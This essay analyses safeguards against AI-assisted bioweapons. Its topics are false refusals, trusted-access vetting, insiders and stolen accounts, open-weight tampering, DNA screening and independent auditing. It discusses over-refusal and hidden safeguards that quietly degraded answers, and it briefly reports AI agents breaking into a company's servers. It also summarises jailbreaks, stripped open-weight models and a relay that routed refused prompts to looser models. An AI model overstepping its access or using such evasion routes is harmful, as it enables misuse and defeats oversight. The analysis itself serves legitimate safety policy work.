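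An 85% reduction can still leave many refusals if the first classifier blocked nearly everything. If it had blocked 90% of biology requests, for example, the new one would still block 13 or 14%. Some of these refusals are deliberate, because Anthropic keeps a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier refusals had added little protection, but confirming this would require running the same red-team attacks on both classifiers.

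Tests of the model itself suggest that safeguards now hinder scientific work only slightly on average. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which like their predecessors differ only in their safeguards, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But the effect can be large in one field even when the average is small. For protein design, Anthropic lists a score for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

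Users can't report a false refusal if they don't know it has happened. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced language models. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The case didn't involve biology, but a biologist whose answers got worse because of a hidden safeguard might blame the question or trust a poor result.

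People also disagree about which refusals are false. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology, says in *Anthropic Park* that the chikungunya project in Anthropic's misuse cases could not produce anything useful to humanity. The scientists who applied for the grant presumably thought it could. A developer that measures false refusals therefore has to say who decided which requests were legitimate.

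A limit that a developer could fail might read as follows:

> In each of ten named fields of biology, working scientists get useful answers to at least 95% of the legitimate requests that a panel of specialists has written. The answers come from either the public product or a programme the scientists can join within two weeks.

Fable 5 would not have met this standard in August because it had no such programme for virologists. The numbers are debatable, but a separate limit for each field prevents good results in ecology from hiding bad ones in virology.

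### How trusted access works

Trusted access programmes give vetted users more access than the public gets, so a developer can keep a strict classifier on the public product without blocking everyone who needs more. If 80% of the 5,000 false refusals in the example went to people who then joined a programme with suitable safeguards, 1,000 would remain.

**Vetting.** Organisations can apply to OpenAI's programme for biology. According to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, after staff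 had manually checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected information properly. Google DeepMind offers "trusted researchers" its latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures, but its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) gives no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

**Unlocking.** OpenAI has two levels of access in biology. The first lets vetted organisations use its main models for legitimate biological work. The second provides GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model. OpenAI first offered it to companies in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and since September 2026 eligible organisations anywhere can apply. According to OpenAI's description of its special access programme, approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still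 block help with weaponisation.

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In late August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now also offers Mythos models, with safeguards that permit more biology work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of cybersecurity access: Defense Access for analysing malicious software and weaknesses, Red Team Access for authorised simulated attacks, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic tried Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. Without verification, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the other four succeeded.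 With Red Team Access, they stopped none and 34 of the 50 succeeded. The test doesn't measure how often the safeguards block permitted work, because most of the tasks were presumably meant to be off limits to the lower tiers.

OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. A small group is easier to vet and monitor, but limiting access this way leaves most network defenders without those capabilities.

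**Logging.** Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. Customers with unpublished drug designs have good reason to want nothing stored, and the company plans a system that monitors data in the customer's own storage. Until then, some customers in the cyber programme can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data. Such arrangements carry a risk. Wain-Hobson quotes Anthropic as admitting that, after it banned the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

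OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and can suspend them without a refund. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme.

### How an insider or a thief could get through

An insider passes vetting because their credentials are real. The people in Anthropic's biological misuse cases were working scientists, and vetting an employer reveals little about what one employee wants. Dario Amodei has suggested relying on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials, according to The Irish Times. Those protocols may well help with insiders, but many of them control who enters a laboratory and what leaves it, and an employee could question a model from home.

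Someone who steals an approved account gets its permissions without any vetting. The 24-hour reporting deadline helps only once the customer suspects something, and a thief who asks a few questions a day in the laboratory's usual style might escape notice for weeks. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials on public forums and black markets, which could catch a thief who sells an account but probably not one who quietly uses it.

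One advantage of a programme over the public product is that the developer knows what the customer is supposed to be doing. Questions about poxviruses would stand out if they came from a diabetes laboratory, but not if they came from an insider at a poxvirus laboratory, so the remaining blocks on weaponisation matter a great deal. To test those blocks, a developer could give its red team an approved account and a plausible research project, because testing from an ordinary public account can't show how well they work.

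The risk grows with the number of users. If one account in 1,000 is compromised each year, a programme with 500 users would average one compromised account every two years, while one with 50,000 would average 50 a year. A developer that gives more scientists access will therefore need better monitoring or have to accept more risk.

### Scientists' objections

Some objections come from the ideal of open science. Researchers check each other's work by repeating it, which is harder if part of a result depends on a model that only approved organisations can use. Restricted access also lets a company influence which research gets done. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a customer "in its sole discretion", and a user on its forum complains that "Biology is being monopolized".

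Defenders of restrictions can reply that biology has never been completely open, since laboratories don't hand out dangerous pathogens to anyone who asks. More than 100 scientists have also called for tighter limits on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that the people who prevent and respond to outbreaks need equally powerful tools, which vetting lets it provide. These are good reasons for some restrictions, but much weaker reasons for letting the company alone decide what to restrict. A right of appeal to outside biologists would meet part of the objection.

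Researchers outside large institutions have a more practical complaint. A virologist in Taiwan writes on the forum that they can't apply because their university has no institutional account. The genomics researcher worries that scientists in Brazil, who already have less equipment and computing power, will now also have worse AI. Even the American immunology student, who has given OpenAI identification, can't apply as an individual.

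Institutions provide some protection that individuals can't: colleagues who may notice something odd, staff who can investigate it, and enough money to pay the compensation OpenAI demands in the event of misuse. But these are reasons for having certain controls, which a small university could have without buying an enterprise subscription. The student proposes a yearly check of a person's background, qualifications and publications. Anthropic already does something similar in cybersecurity, where individuals with a record of reporting weaknesses may qualify for Defense Access, though not for Red Team Access. A biologist's publications are probably a weaker safeguard, because a malicious insider could have many.

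How much risk to accept from such applicants also depends on the other barriers an attacker faces. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a biosecurity strategy from the think tank RAND, says in a RAND podcast (2026) that "no single intervention is going to be bulletproof", and her strategy combines nine. If the other barriers are strong, developers can let the virologist in Taiwan use the model after fairly light checks. If they are weak, each mistaken approval is more dangerous, and so is keeping the model from people who could develop vaccines.

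## What does one developer's success achieve if other models will help?

A person who can't get an answer from a well-guarded model can try another company's. A developer can therefore show that its own model adds little risk while AI help with weapons remains easy to obtain. Red-teaming and monitoring mostly provide evidence about one product, but the risk to everyone else depends on whether any capable model will help.

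The illustrative requirement for novices limits how many of them can get sustained help from the model. If it instead covered any model they could get hold of, no developer could meet it alone, and one careless company could make all the others fail.

### Going to the least protected model

Suppose that five companies sell models that are equally good at biology. A novice would need 20 weeks to get sustained help from company A's model, 12 weeks from B's, eight from C's, three from D's and half a week from E's. A well-informed novice would use E's and get help in half a week. If A's safeguards improve so that its model takes 40 weeks, the novice still needs only half a week. If E's improve so that its model takes ten weeks, the novice needs three, because D's model is now the easiest to use. Better safeguards therefore add the most delay at the company with the weakest ones, which may well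 be the company least interested in improving them.

Real attackers are less well informed. Some would give up after a few refusals, and others would keep trying the product they already pay for. If a third of the people who would misuse A's model behave like this, A's safeguards stop that third whatever E does. The real share is hard to know.

Models also differ in ability. In the worked example of an uplift calculation, an AI without safeguards raised the average chance of success from 0.14% to 1.55%. Suppose a weaker model with no effective safeguards would raise it to 1%. Perfect safeguards on the better model would remove about 39% of the uplift, because attackers could still use the weaker one. The safeguards would remove none of it if the weaker model caught up.

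Outside biology, attackers seem to have good alternatives, since FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks for two of four leading hosted models. It found none in biology for any of the four, so an attacker seeking help with biology has more reason to look for a model that no company hosts.

### A platform that switched automatically

The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case had automated the switch to another model. According to Business Standard, it gave customers access to Claude through computers in the United States, which got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, a fallback system sent it to another company's model with looser safeguards. Customers didn't have to find a second model or open a second account, and they may not have noticed the refusal.

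The platform passed requests to models that were more likely to answer, whereas Anthropic passes the biology requests it blocks on Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, whose answers should be less dangerous.

When Claude refused, the scientists could still get help from another AI. That help may not have been any good, since a permissive model may be worse at virology than Claude.

The refusal did at least alert Anthropic to the platform. The company worked with partners to take down the relay networks, though the operator soon returned. It also shared its findings with governments and other AI companies where appropriate. A company whose model had answered would have had less reason to investigate. Even if a safeguard can't stop someone from getting help elsewhere, it may reveal who is asking, which is useful if the developer warns the companies whose models that person will try next.

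### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models can run on users' own computers, without the developer's classifiers, account bans and monitoring. The only protections left are the model's refusal training and any gaps in its knowledge. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose.

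Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could remove them.

A novice may not have to get past a model's safeguards alone, because someone more skilled may have already removed them. A jailbreak for a hosted model works until the developer fixes it, but an altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working, and anyone can share it. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version altered to stop it from refusing requests. If he is right, a novice needs little more than a download and a computer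 that can run the model. To protect against novices, the developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to make it resistant to the most skilled person willing to alter it and publish the result.

A model that never learned something dangerous is harder to alter in this way. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several small language models. The models kept their other abilities and largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the missing knowledge. Existing methods applied after training gave less than a tenth of that resistance. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

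Filtering therefore probably works best against novices who don't know which documents to look for, and worst against experts who already have the documents and want help interpreting them. It also has to happen before training. Another company's unfiltered model would remove much of the benefit. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make safeguards that resist tampering, but that closed models can be tampered with too.

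Open-weight models also have benefits that would be hard to replace. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them. The signatories accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In one case reported by CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Claude's safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The signatories also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, but Dario Amodei wrote that the opposite was at least as likely.

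The argument about defenders is much stronger for software than for biology. A company under attack can use a model to defend itself the same day, but a vaccine designed with a model's help still has to be manufactured and distributed.

### How far behind they are

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general capability, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

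Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model in October 2026 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's general index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that such indexes use a simple standard set-up rather than the software that models are trained to work with, so the gap in real use could be different.

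None of these figures is specific to biology. Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear between late summer 2026 and early 2027. It could be better or worse at virology than its general score suggests. Guerra was less worried. She said in August, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She may have had higher thresholds in mind, since her strategy is about catastrophes worse than Covid-19.

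A model could also cross a threshold without anybody noticing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four practices for evaluating open-weight models. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Biological design tools

A lag of a few months offers no protection against biological design tools, because most are already open. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete virus genomes, 16 of which worked, Hindustan Times reports. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the newspaper adds that a fairly small model can do such work in biology if it has the right training data, so an attacker wouldn't need the computing power of a large AI company.

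Guerra told Axios that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. She would give only legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused datasets, and points to human genome data, which researchers already share under similar controls. This could work for new data, but it is probably too late for data that thousands of people have already downloaded.

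AI agents that run these tools for their users also make testing harder. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a design tool may together have capabilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate either one alone. Both developers could then report reassuring results that don't hold for the combination. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends classifiers that filter the inputs and outputs of design tools. Filtering makes sense for a tool hosted on a server, but no company can do it when an open-weight agent runs an open tool on its user's own computer.

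### If a similar model already exists

A company that wants to publish a model may argue that a similar one is already available. This argument is strongest when an open-weight model with the same biological ability is on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it, and anyone can find a version that doesn't refuse. Everyone who would misuse the new model could then misuse the existing one today. The company can argue that it should judge a decision by what it changes, and that holding the new model back would prevent no attacks but would deprive scientists and network defenders of a cheaper or more convenient tool.

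The argument is more tempting in a situation Özcan and colleagues describe, where one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The careful company loses customers, and attackers get the help anyway.

The argument is hard to fault if the two models are equivalent, but companies usually publish models because they are better than what exists. Suppose that the best available model gives a would-be attacker a 1% chance of success, that each new release raises this by 0.2 percentage points, and that every company accepts an increase of up to 0.25 points over the best model available at the time. After ten releases the chance is 3%, and no company has broken its rule. If the companies had measured from the original 1%, the second release would have exceeded the limit. Anthropic avoids this problem for novel weapons by measuring from a fixed 2023 baseline.

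It also matters whether the existing model is hosted. If it is, its developer may later repair the safeguards, but the repair would be pointless if another company had published the weights of an equivalent model. A company therefore can't fairly justify publishing weights by pointing to a weakness in a competitor's hosted model that may be temporary.

The argument is weaker still when the similar model is only expected. If one company publishes because it thinks a rival will do so in four months, and the rival reasons the same way, the help may become available because of their predictions.

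Even a model that is equivalent to those already available may add some risk. Novices find it hard to tell when a model is wrong, and someone with two models can compare their answers. Comparing would help only where the models make different mistakes, and it would probably help less than having one better model.

A developer that defends a release by arguing that other models would help anyway could publish estimates of both the risk that its release adds and the risk from all available models compared with a fixed year. It might then be able to justify the release without implying that AI help is hard to get.

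### What a delay of months is worth

If open-weight models catch up in four months, safeguards on hosted models mostly provide four months of protection. In the earlier example with ten attempts a year, an unguarded AI added $14.1 billion of expected harm annually. Perfect safeguards would prevent about $4.7 billion of that harm in the four months before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

The delay also recurs with each generation, since attackers are always using the models of four months ago. If the risk from the best models doubled every year, a four-month lag would keep the risk about 21% lower, and an eight-month lag about 37% lower. If the risk doubled every four months, a four-month lag would halve it. Delay therefore reduces risk most when AI is improving fastest, if the lag doesn't shrink. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly since October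 2025, but one unusually good open-weight release could reverse that.

Defenders can also use the time. In cybersecurity, people with trusted access to a closed model could spend six months finding and fixing flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. The benefit would be smaller for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

Biology has fewer quick fixes. RAND (2026) warns that some of the safeguards it recommends will take years to build, test and deploy, and four months is only a ninth of a three-year programme. Meanwhile, a novice attacker with a year-long project could spend the first few months practising laboratory techniques and have a better model by the time the difficult questions come up.

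### Screening DNA orders

Whichever model a person uses, somebody still has to make the weapon. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene at present, because an order shows what someone wants and who they are. The supplier can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones, check the customer, refuse to ship the order and report a suspicious buyer to the police. It can do this without knowing whether the buyer used Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook.

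AI makes the sequence check less reliable. Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could preserve a harmful structure while looking harmless to screening software, according to a seminar document from the Asia Centre for Health Security (ACHS, 2026). The finding prompted work on better detection. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screening against fixed lists of sequences won't be enough once novel organisms are relatively easy to design, though it judges such design to be well beyond the AI systems of its time.

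One response is to record where a design came from. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design tools keep records that reveal any later tampering, so that a supplier can check more than the sequence. Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a watermark inside a protein. Both methods work only if the design tool supports them. An attacker using an old open tool would submit a design with no record or watermark, but so would many honest laboratories.

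A supplier can check the customer without recognising the sequence, although this won't stop an insider at a genuine laboratory. As with models, an attacker can also go to the least careful supplier. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists unscreened vendors and orders split into fragments among the things that weaken physical barriers.

A law could probably deal with careless DNA suppliers more easily than with careless model developers, because suppliers have premises and must ship a physical product. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the United States to require screening and record-keeping from DNA suppliers and from manufacturers of synthesis machines. Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026 that Congress had not yet passed such a law.

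### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 strategy combines DNA screening with eight other measures. It targets the worst cases, which Guerra describes in a RAND podcast as events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. The measures fall into four groups. The table's judgements about restricting access and screening, and about deterring funded groups and states, follow RAND's. The others are inferences from how the measures work.

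| Group | What it includes | Lone individual with few resources | Funded group or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access (three measures) | Safeguards for open-source models; managed access to sensitive AI systems | Could stop them | Can often work around it |
| Screening (one measure) | Wider checks on biological products and the people who buy them | Could stop them | Can often work around it |
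| Detecting misuse (two measures) | Monitoring AI use in real time; sharing warning signs between companies and governments | Could expose them if they use monitored services | Could expose them, but they can hide better or use their own models |
| Deterring attacks (three measures) | Early warning of outbreaks; attribution, meaning finding out who was responsible; rapid response | Little effect on someone who doesn't mind being caught | The best chance of discouraging them |

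Guerra says model safeguards "might stop a lone actor" but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Such a state may still hold back if it expects other countries to identify it and contain the outbreak quickly, since it would then risk retaliation for little gain. The Belfer Center calls a related strategy "deterrence by resilience". Early warning and rapid response would also save lives if deterrence failed, whereas model safeguards can't do so once an attack has begun.

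A simple calculation shows how much the other barriers matter when models fail. Suppose that safeguards on models stop 50% of novices' attempts, DNA screening stops 80% of those that remain, and detection stops 30% of the rest. About 7% get through. If an open-weight model makes the safeguards on hosted models irrelevant, 14% get through. The risk has doubled, but the other barriers still stop 86% of attempts. For a state that makes its own DNA and runs its own models, only detection is left, and 70% get through. (All these figures are invented.)

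The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Guerra writes that AI could increase the danger by helping people acquire a weapon, design a novel one, or get around biosecurity controls. A model that did all three could weaken several barriers at once, in which case the 14% would be too low.

Barriers could work better together if companies shared warning signs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's reasoning that someone may try several models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different vendors, while each company sees only something ambiguous. In a case like the chikungunya platform, one developer would refuse a request, another would see the same request arrive from a reseller, and a supplier might later see an order. Only someone who had all three signs could recognise that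 they belonged to one project. No single company can build the system for combining such signs, and RAND finds that several of its measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A person who uses an open-weight model at home also leaves no record with a developer, so investigators would have to rely on the physical purchases.

Some governments have begun to pay for work of this kind. In 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research, the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the companies provide the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab is meant to help make safe.

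## Who should check the claim, and what happens when it fails?

Most public evidence about safeguards comes from the companies that built them. These companies know their systems better than anyone else, but they also want to sell them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. For now, developers mostly make both decisions themselves.

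### Why a developer's own verdict is weak evidence

A developer that judges its own safeguards chooses the threshold, the test and when to stop testing. A vague threshold lets it pass with almost any result, and an easy test can make weak safeguards look strong. The developer can also stop testing when the results look good, which is harder for a reader to notice than a vague threshold or an easy test.

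A developer could support the illustrative requirement for novices by showing that 29 independent testers had all failed to get sustained help. But if the safeguards are too weak and each tester has a 10% chance of success, all 29 will still fail just under 5% of the time. Suppose that after each round in which a tester succeeds, the developer patches the safeguards and recruits another 29 people, but the patches make no difference. Within ten rounds, the developer has about a 38% chance of getting one in which all 29 testers fail. If it published only that round, its report would be accurate but badly misleading. The developer might sincerely believe that its last patch had worked. A checker therefore needs a record of every round.

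The consequences of a bad result can also affect the verdict. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a new capability threshold could mean adopting very burdensome safeguards or even pausing, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI report that this was part of the justification for rewriting the policy. Anthropic acted against that incentive in May 2025, when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

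When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It may well have been right that this would prevent rushed work, but the same company had written the rule, broken it, assessed the risk and changed it.

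A developer's admissions of failure deserve more trust than its reassurances, because it has little to gain from inventing a failure. For example, readers had good reason to believe Anthropic when it disclosed that experts outside its bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for one of its systems.

### What different checkers can see

The main alternatives to self-assessment have different kinds of access, so they would notice different failures.

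| Checker | What they can examine | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red team under contract | The safeguards in use, and any internal details the developer shares | Requests outside the developer's list, and tests by other teams |
| Government institute | Several companies' safeguards, before and after release | Details that companies decline to share |
| Independent auditor | Internal documents, decisions and controls | Weaknesses that appear only when someone attacks the system |
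| The public | The released product and published reports | Monitoring, unpublished tests and models still in development |

A contracted red team can be highly skilled and still depend on the developer for its questions, its pay and permission to publish. A government institute is more independent, and it can compare companies because the same specialists test all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards both before and after release. But under its guidance, developers can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of those involved, so a reviewer may have to judge a system without seeing all of it.

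Members of the public can test models without an invitation from the developer. FAR.AI compared four companies' models and found cheap jailbreaks for two of them, a result that those two companies had little reason to publish. However, outside testers can't see what the developer does after the model answers, so they might count a jailbreak as a success when the developer had noticed it and was about to ban the account.

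Reviewing a developer's documents can reveal failures that attacks on its model miss. For about a year, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms. A red team could have tested the public product for months without finding this. An auditor with a list of every route to the model might have found it in an afternoon, and so might an employee who knew how the platforms worked.

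Employees can see a great deal, but they risk their jobs by speaking up. Illinois will require large developers to let staff who work on serious safety incidents report dangers anonymously, with monthly updates on the investigation. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### How much oversight companies have promised

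Companies could write independent checks into their own policies without waiting for a law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, the documents that explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' scores on each criterion would have scored 54%.

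The largest gap was in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Internal auditors and risk officers are common in other industries, and AI companies could adopt them without a scientific advance.

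All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. An auditor would find it hard to show that a company had broken such a promise.

The percentages measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good safeguards and a policy that says little about them would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would give less weight to the 18%. The 54% is harder to dismiss because at least one competitor had already made each commitment it is based on.

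The results are also from 2025, before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards.

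### Publishing enough without helping attackers

Publishing a working jailbreak in a report would make it available to anyone. Publishing the test questions might show a novice which problems to work on, and the developer could train its classifiers to block those exact questions, which would spoil the test. But if a developer says only that its safeguards passed, readers can't tell whether the questions were too hard or the grader missed successful attacks.

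Waiting for the developer to fix a jailbreak solves only part of this problem. FAR.AI's attacks came mostly from public sources, and they failed completely against two companies' models but worked well on two others. So a method that no longer works on one model may still work on another.

Many of the most informative facts about a test are safe to publish because they reveal little about how to defeat a safeguard. These include the number of testers, their hours and pay, the definition of success, the number of rounds and the rate of false refusals. Publishing them would let readers identify a test that was too short or a result the developer had selected. A developer that withholds these facts should have to explain why, because the danger of helping attackers is a weak excuse.

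State laws allow more secrecy than this. California's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Illinois has the same rule. Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but it gives a company a reason to hide embarrassing details that would not help an attacker.

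Readers can't judge a redaction without seeing the missing text, so somebody trustworthy has to see it for them. In Illinois, the independent auditor will have access to the unredacted documents. The rule on redactions is in the section of the law that the auditor checks, so the auditor could presumably object to an unnecessary one. The developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. These restrictions seem reasonable for information about weapons, although they would slow down a long technical review.

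Anthropic's policy describes a different kind of confidential review, in which outside experts receive a risk report with only legally necessary redactions, then publish their own assessment of its reasoning and of what the company removed from the public version. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. It must keep confidential information secret, but is otherwise free to criticise the company. This handles the secrecy problem well, because the public can find out whether an informed outsider disagrees without being told how to attack the model.

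Under version 3.0, Anthropic must commission a review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither condition concerns weapons, so a model could cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons without triggering a review. When there is a review, the reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and another senior official have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. The company may already have released the model by then.

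In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, so company executives no longer have sole control over whether a review takes place. It would still be better to finish the review before the release. Anthropic says only that it will try to work towards finishing it before the board and the trust review the report. The company argues that no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

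### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to publish a safety policy, to follow that policy, or to have safeguards that meet an outside standard. A developer with weak safeguards can meet the first two requirements by publishing a policy that promises little.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on the first two. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the narrower bill as "very light-touch". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says it intends to create transparency and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

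New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), California, New York and Illinois all require the developers they cover to publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

In California, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage companies to make their promises vaguer. A company could plainly break a promise to keep its classifiers running on every route to a model, so that promise creates more legal risk than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which the company probably couldn't plainly break.

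Companies can also separate their public promises from their legal obligations. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in a separate, less well-known compliance framework. Breaking a promise in the policy may therefore not be illegal.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

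The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before release, and uses third parties to assess them. But the law doesn't specify how hard the safeguards should be to evade, how long a red team should work, or how many harmful answers are too many. A company could pass the audit by following an undemanding framework. It could also make the framework less demanding if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

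The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, but information that is publicly available in a similar form doesn't, unless the only other source is another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same one.

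The definition is narrower for cyberattacks, covering only those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. In most of the cyber cases Anthropic published in September, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, so a similar attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

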